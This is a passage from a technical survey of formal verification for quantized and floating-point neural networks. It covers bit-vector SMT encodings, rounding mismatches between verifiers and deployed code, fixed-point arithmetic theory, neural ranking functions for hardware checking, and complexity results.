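*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) covers a much wider range of precisions, up to 32 bits, on two small networks. One classifies iris flowers into three species and the other recognizes vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images. Each property requires the network to give the right class for every input in a region around a reference input. The table shows five of the ten flower properties whose verdict changed with the number of bits. The number after each species is the size of the region.

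| Property | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 to 31 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa, 50 | holds | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| Versicolor, 20 | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Versicolor, 40 | holds | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Versicolor, 50 | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
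| Virginica, 40 | holds | fails | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds |

The verdict for Versicolor with a region of 40 changes four times before it settles at 12 bits. All flower properties hold at 6 bits, probably because the output of such a coarse network hardly changes with its input. A proof at very low precision therefore may not indicate a good network.

The 2021 paper attributes the erratic verdicts to properties that are so close to failing that any small change in the implementation can change the result. The larger the region, the more likely such a property is to be violated. Most other verdicts were stable, and those for the vowels largely settled at 14 bits. Verdicts can also depend on the look-up tables that the verifier uses in place of smooth activation functions. A finer table changed the verdict on one vowel property from violated to proved.

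Exact verification has tended to find less robustness at lower precision. *QVIP* (2022) reports that MNIST networks with similar accuracies differed considerably in robustness, and those with more bits were robust on more images. For one architecture, the largest change that left the prediction intact averaged 5 grey levels at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits. These averages cover only the images on which the solver finished (59 and 68 out of 100), so the comparison is approximate.

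For larger networks, the evidence comes from attacks instead of proofs. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) found that conventional quantization made a Wide ResNet image classifier easier to fool, even when its accuracy on ordinary images had not dropped. Rounding can remove a small disturbance or magnify it. With a step size of 1, the values 0.1 and 0.4 both round to 0, so their difference disappears. The values 0.4 and 0.6 are closer together but round to 0 and 1, so a difference of 0.2 becomes 1. The paper found that rounding helped only against small disturbances, and that the magnification over successive layers was worse with fewer bits.

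Quantization can also make a network more robust. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a network with 6-bit weights and activations withstood attacks slightly better than the adversarially trained full-precision network, with an advantage of 2.07%. Such gains should be treated with caution, because gradient-based attacks can fail on low-bit networks for lack of good gradients, as Jia and Rinard's training experiments with binarized networks showed. The exact results avoid this problem, and they also include images on which only the quantized network is robust. Giacobbe and colleagues' 6-bit network was robust on 8 of the 21 images on which their real-valued network was not.

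### The gap between real numbers and floating point

Rounding errors are far smaller with 32-bit floating-point numbers, but they can still invalidate a proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They ran each network with five implementations of its convolutional layers, all available in PyTorch.

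Jia and Rinard tested 32 images per dataset, altering their brightness so that the verifier's proof only just held. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found a permitted change that altered the predicted class, although the verifier had reported that no such change existed. The number ranged from 1 to 25 of the 32 images, depending on the dataset and implementation, and was highest for a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors.

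A verifier and the deployed program can compute different results because they perform different sequences of roundings. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) illustrates this with a sum of three numbers. In 64-bit floating point, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one bit more than the format can store and is rounded down to 2⁵³. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the result is 1. A convolution adds up many products, and different libraries and processors add them in different orders. Some verifiers also merge consecutive layers into one, which changes the roundings again. If the correct class leads by less than the resulting differences, the verifier and the program can predict different classes.

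The experiment deliberately chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the 82 cases do not mean that a quarter of proofs are wrong in practice. Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on the MNIST images, and it proved robustness for 29 of the 32 originals and none of the altered ones. An incomplete verifier requires a larger safety margin than necessary, which can absorb small rounding errors.

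That margin is not a guarantee. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes violations of certified robustness for unaltered test images. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and has itself been formally verified. It declares an image robust if, for every other class,

m > L · ε

where m is the lead of the predicted class, ε is the permitted distance from the image, and L is an upper bound on how fast the lead can shrink per unit of distance. Since L is usually an overestimate, one might expect the check to have room for rounding.

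Murray nevertheless found false certificates for all three of the certifier's original networks, but only at tiny permitted distances. These distances were at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 64-bit numbers, about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers, and about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. The distances that matter for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3, and at those distances a search using 32-bit arithmetic found no false certificate for any ordinary test image. There is thus little evidence that verdicts often change for normally trained networks in 32-bit floating point.

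A user verifying an untrusted network cannot rely on how rarely normal networks go wrong, because its maker may want to deceive the verifier. Murray constructed versions of the three networks with inflated rounding errors. They lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and their certificates were nearly unchanged. The search then refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for MNIST images, 2.5% of those for pictures of clothing and 7.9% of those for CIFAR-10. These are lower bounds, because the search can miss violations. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes only in a particular hardware or software environment. None of the verifiers they tested detected this.

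### Making the verifier and the program agree

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a slightly larger region than necessary, for instance changes of up to 0.1 to support a claim about 0.09999, because nothing limits the error to that difference. Murray instead computes a bound on the rounding error over the whole region and requires the lead to exceed L · ε by at least that much. Most certificates still held under this requirement on every tested network except the CIFAR-10 one.

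*ProCerDCL* (2026) runs the compiled network on sampled inputs and derives a probabilistic guarantee, without modelling the arithmetic. On two sets of 8-bit programs built by Nvidia's TensorRT, it reached a conclusion for 199 of 200 inputs. Unlike an exact proof, a probabilistic guarantee still allows rare counterexamples.

Jia and Rinard also suggest using quantization itself to remove the mismatch. Suppose all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁. Every exact weighted sum is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If an implementation's error is at most E, and

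s₀s₁ > 2E

then rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ restores the exact value. In a binarized layer, both step sizes are 1, so any error below 0.5 disappears. The order of the additions no longer matters, and the verifier and the program can compute the same function.

In a network with several bits per number, each layer must also scale its sums back down to a few bits, so exact sums are not enough. The processors in Shin's comparison differed at this scaling step.

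## 2020–2021: Encoding integer arithmetic in bit-vector and fixed-point logic

Giacobbe and colleagues reached their verdicts on 6- to 10-bit networks with what they describe as the first complete verification method for quantized networks. Counting literals no longer works for such networks, because each neuron outputs a multi-bit number rather than just the result of a threshold test. The method therefore encodes the network's integer arithmetic directly in bit-vector logic and uses an SMT solver to translate it into clauses.

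### One neuron as a bit-vector formula

The example neuron with weights (3, −2), bias 1, a shift of 2 and a 2-bit output takes three equations, joined by AND:

s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1

t = ashr(s, 2)

y = ite(t < 0, 0, ite(t > 3, 3, t))

Here ashr is an arithmetic right shift and ite means "if-then-else". If the inputs are unsigned 3-bit integers (0 to 7), s lies between −13 and 22, which fits in a signed 6-bit integer (−32 to 31).

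For the inputs (0, 7), s is −13, which is 110011 in binary. An arithmetic shift copies the sign bit into the empty places and gives 111100, or −4, which the clamp turns into 0. A shift that filled the empty places with zeros would give 001100, or 12, and the neuron would return its largest output instead of its smallest.

The register for s has to be wide enough. Bit-vector arithmetic wraps around as a chip does, so a register that is too narrow makes the formula describe a different network. The product of two k-bit numbers needs up to 2k bits, and adding up n products needs about log₂(n) more. With one further bit for the sign, Henzinger and colleagues give the safe width as

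2k + log₂(n) + 1

For 6-bit values and 784 inputs, this is 12 + 9.6 + 1 = 22.6, so the register needs 23 bits.

The choice of rounding can change a neuron's output when the bias is added after the shift. Giacobbe and colleagues use this order and describe the rounding as towards zero, but the arithmetic shift in their formula rounds down. With a sum of −5 and a shift of 2, rounding −1.25 towards zero gives −1, while the shift gives −2. Adding a bias of 3 then gives 2 with rounding towards zero and 1 with the shift. The formula is correct for hardware that uses an arithmetic shift. In the example neuron, which adds the bias first, the rounding cannot change the output because the clamp turns every negative result into 0.

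### Why long sums are expensive

When the solver bit-blasts the formula, the shift adds no gates and the clamp adds very few. The sign bit shows whether t is negative. If t is nonnegative, an OR of all bits above the lowest two shows whether it exceeds 3.

Multiplying an input by a fixed weight means adding one shifted copy of the input for each 1 in the weight's binary form. For example, 45 is 101101 in binary, so 45x is a sum of four shifted copies of x and takes three additions. All these copies are then terms in the neuron's sum.

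The additions make up most of the formula. In each bit position, a full adder adds two bits and the carry from the position to the right. It takes 14 clauses, eight for the sum and six for the new carry. A neuron that sums 784 products needs 783 additions, which take about 18,000 full adders and 250,000 clauses in 23-bit registers. A layer of 64 such neurons would need 16 million clauses for the additions alone, although solvers can remove many of these clauses before the search.

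Adders are also hard to reason about. As with Sinz's compact binary counter, the solver may have to branch on many bits before it detects that a sum is out of range.

Giacobbe and colleagues reduced the cost by changing the order of the additions. Hardware usually adds one product at a time to a running total, and the obvious encoding copies this:

((w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + w₃x₃) + w₄x₄

Their balanced encoding splits the sum in half again and again:

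(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + (w₃x₃ + w₄x₄)

A running total and a balanced sum take the same number of additions and give the same result if nothing overflows. But with 784 inputs, the first product passes through 783 additions in the running total and only 10 in the balanced sum. Giacobbe and colleagues report the balanced sum's benefit as an observation. A plausible reason for it is that the solver has far fewer consequences to work through when it decides one input bit.

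The table shows median times for the robustness queries on their digit classifier, with a limit of 16 hours per query. All times are for Boolector, an SMT solver specialized in bit-vectors.

| Order of additions | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 3 h 25 min | over 16 h | over 16 h | over 16 h | over 16 h |
| Balanced | 18 min | 1 h 29 min | 3 h 41 min | 5 h 34 min | 8 h 58 min |

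The other solvers failed even at 6 bits with either order. Z3 and Yices2 ran out of time, and CVC4 ran out of memory. The classifier has 890 neurons by the paper's count, but 784 of these are input pixels, so the formula only has to encode the other 106. Giacobbe and colleagues also tried a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons and 98.56% accuracy. At 6 bits, they proved robustness for 99% of the tested images in a median time of 3 hours and 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, every query timed out.

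### A logic with explicit rounding and overflow

In a bit-vector formula, rounding and overflow are implicit in the choice of shifts and register widths. *An SMT Theory of Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Baranowski, He and colleagues, 2020) proposed making them explicit. Verifiers for fixed-point programs already existed, but each had its own definition of the arithmetic, which made them hard to compare.

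A fixed-point number is an integer divided by a fixed power of two. The theory has a type for every combination of total bits and fractional bits, signed or unsigned. Multiplication and division take two settings:

- The rounding mode is up or down.
- The overflow mode is saturation, which returns the nearest value that fits, or wrap-around, which keeps only the lowest bits.

Addition and subtraction need only the overflow mode, since two numbers with the same denominator add up exactly.

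An unsigned number with three bits, two of them fractional, can take the values 0, 1/4, 2/4 and so on to 7/4. The exact product of 5/4 and 6/4 is 7.5/4, which rounds down to 7/4 or up to 8/4. Because 8/4 does not fit, saturation replaces it with 7/4 and wrap-around replaces it with 0. The theory always rounds before it handles overflow. In the opposite order, 7.5/4 would count as in range, and rounding up would then produce a value outside the type.

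The fixed-point theory has no mode for rounding to the nearest value, which TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit scheme uses. One can express this rounding by computing in a format with more fractional bits, adding half a step and rounding down.

The overflow mode also determines when the balanced encoding is allowed. With signed 4-bit integers, which run from −8 to 7, consider 6 + 5 − 5. A saturating adder that works from left to right reduces 11 to 7 and returns 2, but if it computes 5 − 5 first, it returns 6. With wrap-around, 11 becomes −5, and subtracting 5 gives −10, which wraps back to 6. Reordering is therefore exact for accumulators that wrap around or never overflow, but if the accumulator saturates after every addition, the encoding must add in the same order as the hardware.

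Baranowski and colleagues built two solving methods, one that translates the theory into bit-vectors and one into real arithmetic. They tested both on 218 problems adapted from a floating-point benchmark, each with all four combinations of modes. The solvers generally did better with bit-vectors, especially for wrap-around, which a bit-vector solver handles with almost no extra work but which requires a non-linear remainder operation over the reals.

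Baranowski and colleagues then used the bit-vector version, with Boolector and the balanced sums, on two small 8-bit networks. One has eight hidden neurons and balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They divided the possible cart positions and pole angles into 64 cells and checked whether the network could ever push in a given direction in each cell. The controller relies mainly on the angle, always pushing left above one threshold and always pushing right below another. This pattern is lopsided, although the task is symmetrical. The other network has 16 hidden neurons and predicts students' mathematics scores. Changing a student's gender from male to female can lower the predicted score by 11.5 points out of 100, but changing the gender never moves any student's score by 11.75 points.

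The theory makes it easier to state exactly which arithmetic a proof covers, but it does not speed up the proof, since the solver still works on the same adders.

### Three ways to shrink the formula

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks against bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard. They kept the balanced bit-vector encoding and looked for parts of it that a given query does not need.

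Their method first uses interval analysis to compute a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the first input of the example neuron lies between 4 and 6 and the second between 2 and 4, then s is at least 12 − 8 + 1 = 5 and at most 18 − 4 + 1 = 15, so t lies between 1 and 3. In a quantized network, the clamp limits how wide these ranges can get.

The ranges make it possible to remove branches of the clamp. Since t is already between 0 and 3 in this example, the formula can simply say y = t. For an output of N bits, the general rules are:

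- If t is never above 0, the output is 0.
- If t is never below 2^N − 1, the output is 2^N − 1.
- If t always lies between these limits, the clamp disappears.
- If t can cross only one limit, one of the two tests remains.

The ranges also show how many bits each variable needs. For a signed number between lb and ub, this is

1 + log₂(max(|lb|, |ub|) + 1)

rounded up. A sum known to lie between −300 and 500 needs 1 + log₂(501), or about 9.97, so 10 bits are enough instead of 23.

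The remaining simplification reuses multiplications and does not depend on the ranges. Every neuron in a layer multiplies the same input x by its own weight, and low-bit weights often coincide. Henzinger and colleagues sort the weights by absolute value and derive each product from an earlier one where possible. If the weights are 3, −3, 5, 6 and 12, only 3x and 5x need a multiplication, because −3x is a negation of 3x, and 6x and 12x are shifts of it. Ignoring sign, every nonzero 6-bit signed weight is a power of two times one of 16 odd numbers, so each input needs few multiplications however wide the next layer is. Cheng and colleagues had shared whole partial sums between binarized neurons, but this rarely helps with multi-bit weights because two neurons seldom have matching weights for more than one input.

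### How much each simplification helped

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters. It has the same layer sizes as Giacobbe and colleagues' classifier (784 inputs, then 64, 32 and 10 neurons), but its training took quantization into account. The baseline is Giacobbe and colleagues' encoding, and both versions in the table use Boolector with CaDiCaL as the SAT solver. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

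| Permitted change per pixel | MNIST, baseline | MNIST, simplified | Fashion-MNIST, baseline | Fashion-MNIST, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 of 99 | 99 of 99 | 44 of 87 | 76 of 87 |
| 2 | 20 of 99 | 94 of 99 | 7 of 90 | 73 of 90 |
| 3 | 2 of 96 | 71 of 96 | 1 of 43 | 27 of 43 |
| 4 | 1 of 97 | 54 of 97 | 0 of 44 | 18 of 44 |

The median time for a solved query fell from 2,798 seconds to 5 on MNIST and from 3,105 to 4 on Fashion-MNIST. The means fell less, to 90 and 49 seconds, because some queries still took a very long time.

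Henzinger and colleagues describe the speed-up as more than three orders of magnitude. That holds against the baseline with Lingeling, an older SAT solver, which had a median time of 8,803 seconds on MNIST. When both methods use CaDiCaL, the factor is about 560 on MNIST and 780 on Fashion-MNIST. Changing the SAT solver alone raised the baseline's number of solved queries on MNIST from 63 to 115. But the medians behind these factors cover only solved queries, and the simplified encoding solved many hard queries that the baseline did not, so the true speed-up may be larger.

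To find out where the improvement came from, Henzinger and colleagues switched off one part at a time and repeated the 391 MNIST queries. The times exclude queries that timed out.

| Version | Solved | Total time on solved queries |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 318 | 7.9 h |
| Without reuse of multiplications | 316 | 7.7 h |
| Without minimal widths | 315 | 5.1 h |
| Without clamp simplification | 88 | 83.2 h |
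| Without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 h |

Nearly all of the gain comes from simplifying the clamp. Each of the other two techniques adds two or three solved queries when the rest are enabled. Without clamp simplification, they may reduce the number of solved queries, because that version solved 88, compared with 115 for the plain baseline.

Each clamp has up to three possible outcomes, and the combinations multiply from neuron to neuron, so clamps can make the search hard even though they take few clauses and the adders fill most of the formula. When the permitted change is small, most neurons probably stay on one side of each limit, so the interval analysis determines their clamps' outcomes before the search begins.

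Henzinger and colleagues suggest that smaller adders helped so little because of how Boolector works. Boolector first tries a local search, which changes the values of whole bit-vector variables to look for a solution, and bit-blasts the formula only if that fails. Reusing products and varying the widths makes the bit-blasted formula smaller but ties more variables together, which may hinder the local search. That could make solving much slower. *Bounded Model Checking of RISC-V Machine Code* (2025) cites tests in which local search followed by bit-blasting was up to 1,000 times faster than bit-blasting alone, and notes that bit-blasting discards the structure of the integer operations. Bitwuzla, a more recent bit-vector solver, also combines bit-blasting with other techniques.

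### Checking the C program

These encodings start from a mathematical description of the network, so whether the deployed program matches that description must be checked separately. In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, Sena, Song and colleagues instead start from the program, treating the network as ordinary C code and checking it with ESBMC, a model checker that translates C programs into SMT formulas.

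The engineer gives the input variables arbitrary values, then uses an `assume` statement to restrict them to the region of interest. An `assert` statement after the network's code expresses the property, for instance `assert(y2 > y1)` if the second class should score higher than the first. ESBMC looks for an input that satisfies every assumption and violates the assertion. For a quantized network, the code calls functions such as `fxp_add` and `fxp_mult`, which reproduce fixed-point arithmetic with a chosen number of bits.

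One of the paper's examples shows what this catches. A small network computes

ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

and its output must be at least 2.7. For x₁ = 0.749 and x₂ = 0.498, the real-valued output is 2.745. With six fractional bits, the inputs become 47/64 and 31/64, the output falls to about 2.69, and the assertion fails.

Several preparatory steps speed up the checking. In one, Sena and colleagues use Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, to compute a range for each variable, and insert these ranges into the code as further assumptions. Henzinger and colleagues' interval analysis uses the same idea. The Frama-C ranges worked best when combined with ESBMC's own interval analysis.

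Smooth activation functions become look-up tables. If a function changes by at most λ per unit of input over an interval of length L, a table with at least

1 + Lλ/ε

evenly spaced entries keeps the error below ε. The sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of at most 1/4, needs 1,001 entries between −20 and 20 for an error of 0.01. The proof is then exact only for a program that uses the same table.

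Sena and colleagues report that they can verify networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. They also found that the order of the additions did not affect the time, memory or verdict. This conflicts with Giacobbe and colleagues' experience, perhaps because Sena and colleagues' networks have far fewer inputs per neuron, and so fewer additions to rebalance.

Later work has strengthened the case for checking code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, by Manino, Farias and colleagues, points out that ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, does not specify the order of arithmetic operations. When they translated networks from the verification competition into C, all the known counterexamples stopped working for 2 of the 208 properties that had them.

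However, their results show that general software verifiers cannot yet verify neural network code reliably. On 912 C programs with 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, eight verifiers gave the correct answer in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%. The programs range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Even a one-line function can be hard to verify. SoftSign, defined as x/(1 + |x|), never decreases over the reals, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

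Integer code is easier to bit-blast than floating-point code, so these figures do not measure how well the same tools would do on quantized networks. Manino and colleagues also ran versions of ESBMC going back to 2018 and found that newer ones did not always do better. The annual software verification competition added their programs to its benchmarks starting with the 2026 edition, which gives tool developers a reason to do better on them.

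### Small quantized networks as proofs about hardware

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) also applies the bit-vector encoding to hardware verification, using a small quantized network as a proof that a hardware design behaves correctly.

A chip designer may need to know that a buffer will fill up again and again, however long the chip runs. No finite simulation can show this, but a ranking function can. It assigns a whole number to every circuit state, and the number must decrease in every clock cycle while the buffer is not full. Because the number has a lower limit, it cannot decrease forever, so the buffer must eventually fill.

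In one of the paper's examples, a counter goes up from 0 to 7, where the buffer is full, and back down to 0. In the cycle after the buffer is full, the ranking function is 14. It then falls by one per cycle and reaches 1 when the counter returns to 7.

Finding such a function by hand is difficult for large circuits, so the method trains a network on random simulated runs until the output falls whenever it should. The default network has just two hidden layers, with 8 and 5 neurons. The method then rounds the weights to fixed-point numbers, and Bitwuzla answers a single query:

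Is there a state s and a next state s′ such that the buffer is not full in s and V(s′) > V(s) − 1?

V is the function that the integer network computes. If the answer is no, the proof is complete. If it is yes, the offending step is added to the training data and the process repeats, which happened for only four tasks.

Rounding does not weaken the guarantee here, because the integer network is itself the certificate and need not agree with the real-valued network from training. Quantization also helps the solver, since the circuit is already a bit-vector formula and mixing in real arithmetic tends to slow solvers down.

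Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues had to adapt the encoding to Bitwuzla, which became much slower with negative numbers. They summed the products with positive weights and those with negative weights separately, using absolute values, and subtracted once at the end. They also wrote every multiplication as shifts and additions.

The test set had 194 tasks from ten standard hardware designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The method solved 180, a leading commercial tool solved 156, and the academic model checkers nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57. The method failed on all ten tasks for a display controller because training never produced a valid ranking function for the simulated runs. On a simple data transmitter, it took up to several minutes for tasks that the conventional tools finished in a second or two. For 97% of the tasks, the solver's bit-vector query took longer than training,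 even with 13 hidden neurons.

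## 2021–2026: How hard bit-precise verification is in theory

In 2021, solvers could verify much larger real-valued networks than quantized ones. Henzinger and colleagues proved a theorem that suggested the quantized problem was itself harder, and that the gap was not simply due to less developed tools. In 2026, Alsmann and colleagues identified the assumptions the theorem needs, and ordinary low-bit networks do not meet all of them.

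### Three complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the worst-case time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. In this section, "yes" means that a counterexample exists. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. NEXPTIME is like NP but allows exponentially long certificates and exponential checking time. NP lies inside PSPACE, which lies inside NEXPTIME. NEXPTIME is provably larger than NP. Most researchers expect that PSPACE is too, but nobody has proved it. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

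### Real-valued networks: guess a pattern, then solve a linear program

The natural certificate that a network has a counterexample is the counterexample itself. The 2017 Reluplex paper used this argument to place the verification of ReLU networks against linear constraints in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out a gap in the argument in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. A real-valued input could need any number of digits, and the 2017 proof does not show that a short counterexample exists.

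Their repair is to guess which neurons are active, meaning that their weighted sum is at least 0. An active ReLU passes its sum on unchanged and an inactive one outputs 0, so once the pattern is fixed, the whole network is linear. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 4, two neurons and their sum as output:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1), h₂ = max(0, 2 − x), y = h₁ + h₂

y can reach 3 when only h₁ is active, because x = 4 satisfies the constraints x ≥ 1, x ≥ 2 and x − 1 ≥ 3. The other three activation patterns have no solution. Each pattern gives a linear program that is solvable in polynomial time, so a pattern with a solution is a short certificate. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients also has a solution of polynomial length, which gives the missing bound on the length of the counterexample.

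A real solver cannot guess the right activation pattern, and n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns. But if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, trying every pattern takes polynomial time.

The hardness proof turns a 3SAT formula, in which every clause has three literals, into a network. The inputs 0 and 1 stand for false and true, and ¬b becomes 1 − b. The clause (a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

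which is 0 when a and c are 0 and b is 1, and 1 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. The output adds up the clauses, and the specification requires the sum to equal their number.

Real-valued inputs could cheat by taking values such as 0.5. To prevent this, Sälzer and Lange add the following output for each input and require it to be 0:

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

This function equals |x − ½| − ½, so it is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The corresponding part of the 2017 proof wrongly accepted x = 0.5. Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, and for deeper networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and 0). The problem is therefore NP-complete for real-valued networks, as Cheng and colleagues had shown for binarized ones.

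### A theorem about very wide registers

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard when its outputs must satisfy a bit-vector formula. The formula may use bitwise AND, OR and NOT, and may test whether two bit-vectors are equal. Solving such formulas on their own, without the network, is NP-complete.

The proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas, in which every variable carries "for all" (∀) or "there exists" (∃). Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. A small example is

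∀x₁ ∃x₂: (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

The part after the colon is true when exactly one of the variables is true. The whole formula is true because x₂ can always be the opposite of x₁. In general, a formula is true if the "there exists" variables have truth tables that always make the part after the colon true. Each table gives one variable's value for every combination of the "for all" variables before it, and k "for all" variables have 2^k combinations.

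The reduction stores each truth table in one register of width 2^k, with one bit per combination. Here k = 1, so the registers have two bits.

| | Bit for x₁ = 0 | Bit for x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, produced by the network | 0 | 1 |
| x₂, a free input | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ ∨ x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Both clauses | 1 | 1 |

The specification uses bitwise operations to apply the formula to whole registers and requires every bit of the result to be 1. A solver searching for a network input that meets this requirement is searching for the truth table of x₂. Of the four possible inputs, only the bit string 10 works.

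The order of the quantifiers matters. In ∃x₂ ∀x₁, the value of x₂ may not depend on x₁, so its two bits must be equal. The network enforces this by copying the first bit of the input into the second. That leaves 00 and 11 as the possible values of x₂, which would make the last row of the table 01 and 10 respectively. Neither is 11, so the reordered formula is false.

The network must also produce the row for x₁, using only shifts, additions and subtractions. It starts from a register full of ones. The specification cannot contain this register as a constant, because for large k it has too many digits. Instead, the register is another free input, and two conditions force every bit to 1:

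- Shifting the register right by 2^k − 1 places leaves only its top bit, which must be 1.
- Shifting it right by one place must never put a 1 where the original has a 0. If any bit is 1, the next one must therefore be 1 too.

In the example, shifting 11 right by one place gives 01, and shifting it by two gives 00. The difference is 01, the row for x₁. For longer registers, the difference is one block of zeros followed by ones, and further layers double it by adding shifted copies. Henzinger and colleagues misprint some shift lengths in their appendix, but the construction works with the correct ones.

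The registers can be exponentially wide because their width is written in binary. For 100 "for all" variables, a register has 2¹⁰⁰ bits, but writing 2¹⁰⁰ in binary takes only 101 digits. The description of the network grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables. Henzinger and colleagues also give NEXPTIME as an upper bound, since a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the description.

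No physical device has such registers. An 8-bit register can hold the truth tables of three "for all" variables, and a 32-bit register can hold those of five. The reduction therefore does not show that verifying 8-bit networks is harder than NP.

Writing the width in unary, as eight strokes for the number 8, removes the effect, because the description is then at least as long as the register. Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere (2012) explain in *Complexity of Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width* that quantifier-free bit-vector logic is NP-complete under this convention, since bit-blasting produces a CNF formula of polynomial length. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) note in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* that the 2021 theorem relies on binary widths, and they presume that the problem would be in NP with unary ones.

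### The classification of 2026

Alsmann and colleagues distinguish two ways to specify the bit width in the verification problem. In the first, the network is already quantized, with every weight stored at the device's bit width. In the second, the input is a network whose weights are exact fractions, along with a separate number giving the bit width at which to run it. The second case applies to an engineer who imports a trained network together with advice about its bit width.

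If the specification consists of linear constraints, the problem is NP-complete in both situations, as it is for exact arithmetic. If the specification is a bit-vector formula, the results are as follows:

- For a network that is already quantized, the problem is NP-complete.
- With a separate width, it is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point arithmetic, and for floating-point arithmetic whose exponent has a constant number of bits.
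- With a separate width and general floating-point arithmetic, it is PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME. The exact class is open.

In networks that are already quantized, each input number has as many bits as a stored weight, so a counterexample is never much longer than the network's description. Running the network on it is enough to check either kind of specification in polynomial time. The 3SAT hardness proof still works because it needs only numbers such as ½ and 1, which low-bit formats represent exactly, and about log₂ n bits for the sum over n clauses.

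When the bit width is given separately as a binary number, a counterexample may be too long to write down in polynomial memory. Alsmann and colleagues get around this with an automaton that reads all inputs and outputs together, one bit position at a time, starting from the lowest. For example, if a neuron computes y = 3x, with x = 0101 (5) and y = 1111 (15), the automaton reads the bit pairs (1,1), (0,1), (1,1) and (0,1), with the bit of x first in each pair.

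| Position, from the right | Bit of x | Carry in | 3 × bit + carry | Bit of y | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At each position, the automaton checks the bit of y and then discards it. For a weight of 3, the carry is never more than 2, whether the numbers have 4 bits or 2¹⁰⁰. The automaton also stores its position, a guess about which neurons are active, and a running record of the part below the lowest bit for rounding. At the end, it checks that guess against the sign bits and handles overflow.

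The automaton can compute any digit of a weight when it needs it, so it does not store the digits. For a positive fraction p/q, the i-th binary digit after the point is 1 exactly when 2r ≥ q, where r is the remainder when p · 2^(i−1) is divided by q. For 1/3, this gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A standard method finds r quickly even for i = 2¹⁰⁰.

A second automaton reads the same bits and checks the specification. The combined automaton has exponentially many states, but each has a short description, so a program never has to write them all out. Polynomial memory is known to be enough to decide whether such an automaton can reach an accepting state. A run that reaches an accepting state corresponds to a counterexample.

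Floating-point addition is difficult for an automaton because the two numbers must first be aligned by shifting one of them. If their exponents differ by 1,000, the automaton has to store 1,000 bits of one number before it can add them to the other. If the exponent width is constant, so is the largest possible shift. This restriction holds for some families of formats, such as 32-bit floating point and the 16-bit format bfloat16, which both have 8-bit exponents but differ in precision. Without it, the automaton's memory can grow exponentially.

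### What causes the extra hardness

Henzinger and colleagues argue that the extra hardness comes from the quantized network, since the specification logic alone is only NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues call this a misunderstanding and attribute the extra hardness to the specification language, which is richer than linear constraints. Their own results for fixed-point arithmetic suggest that both explanations are incomplete.

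| | Linear constraints | Bit-vector formula |
|---|---|---|
| Network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
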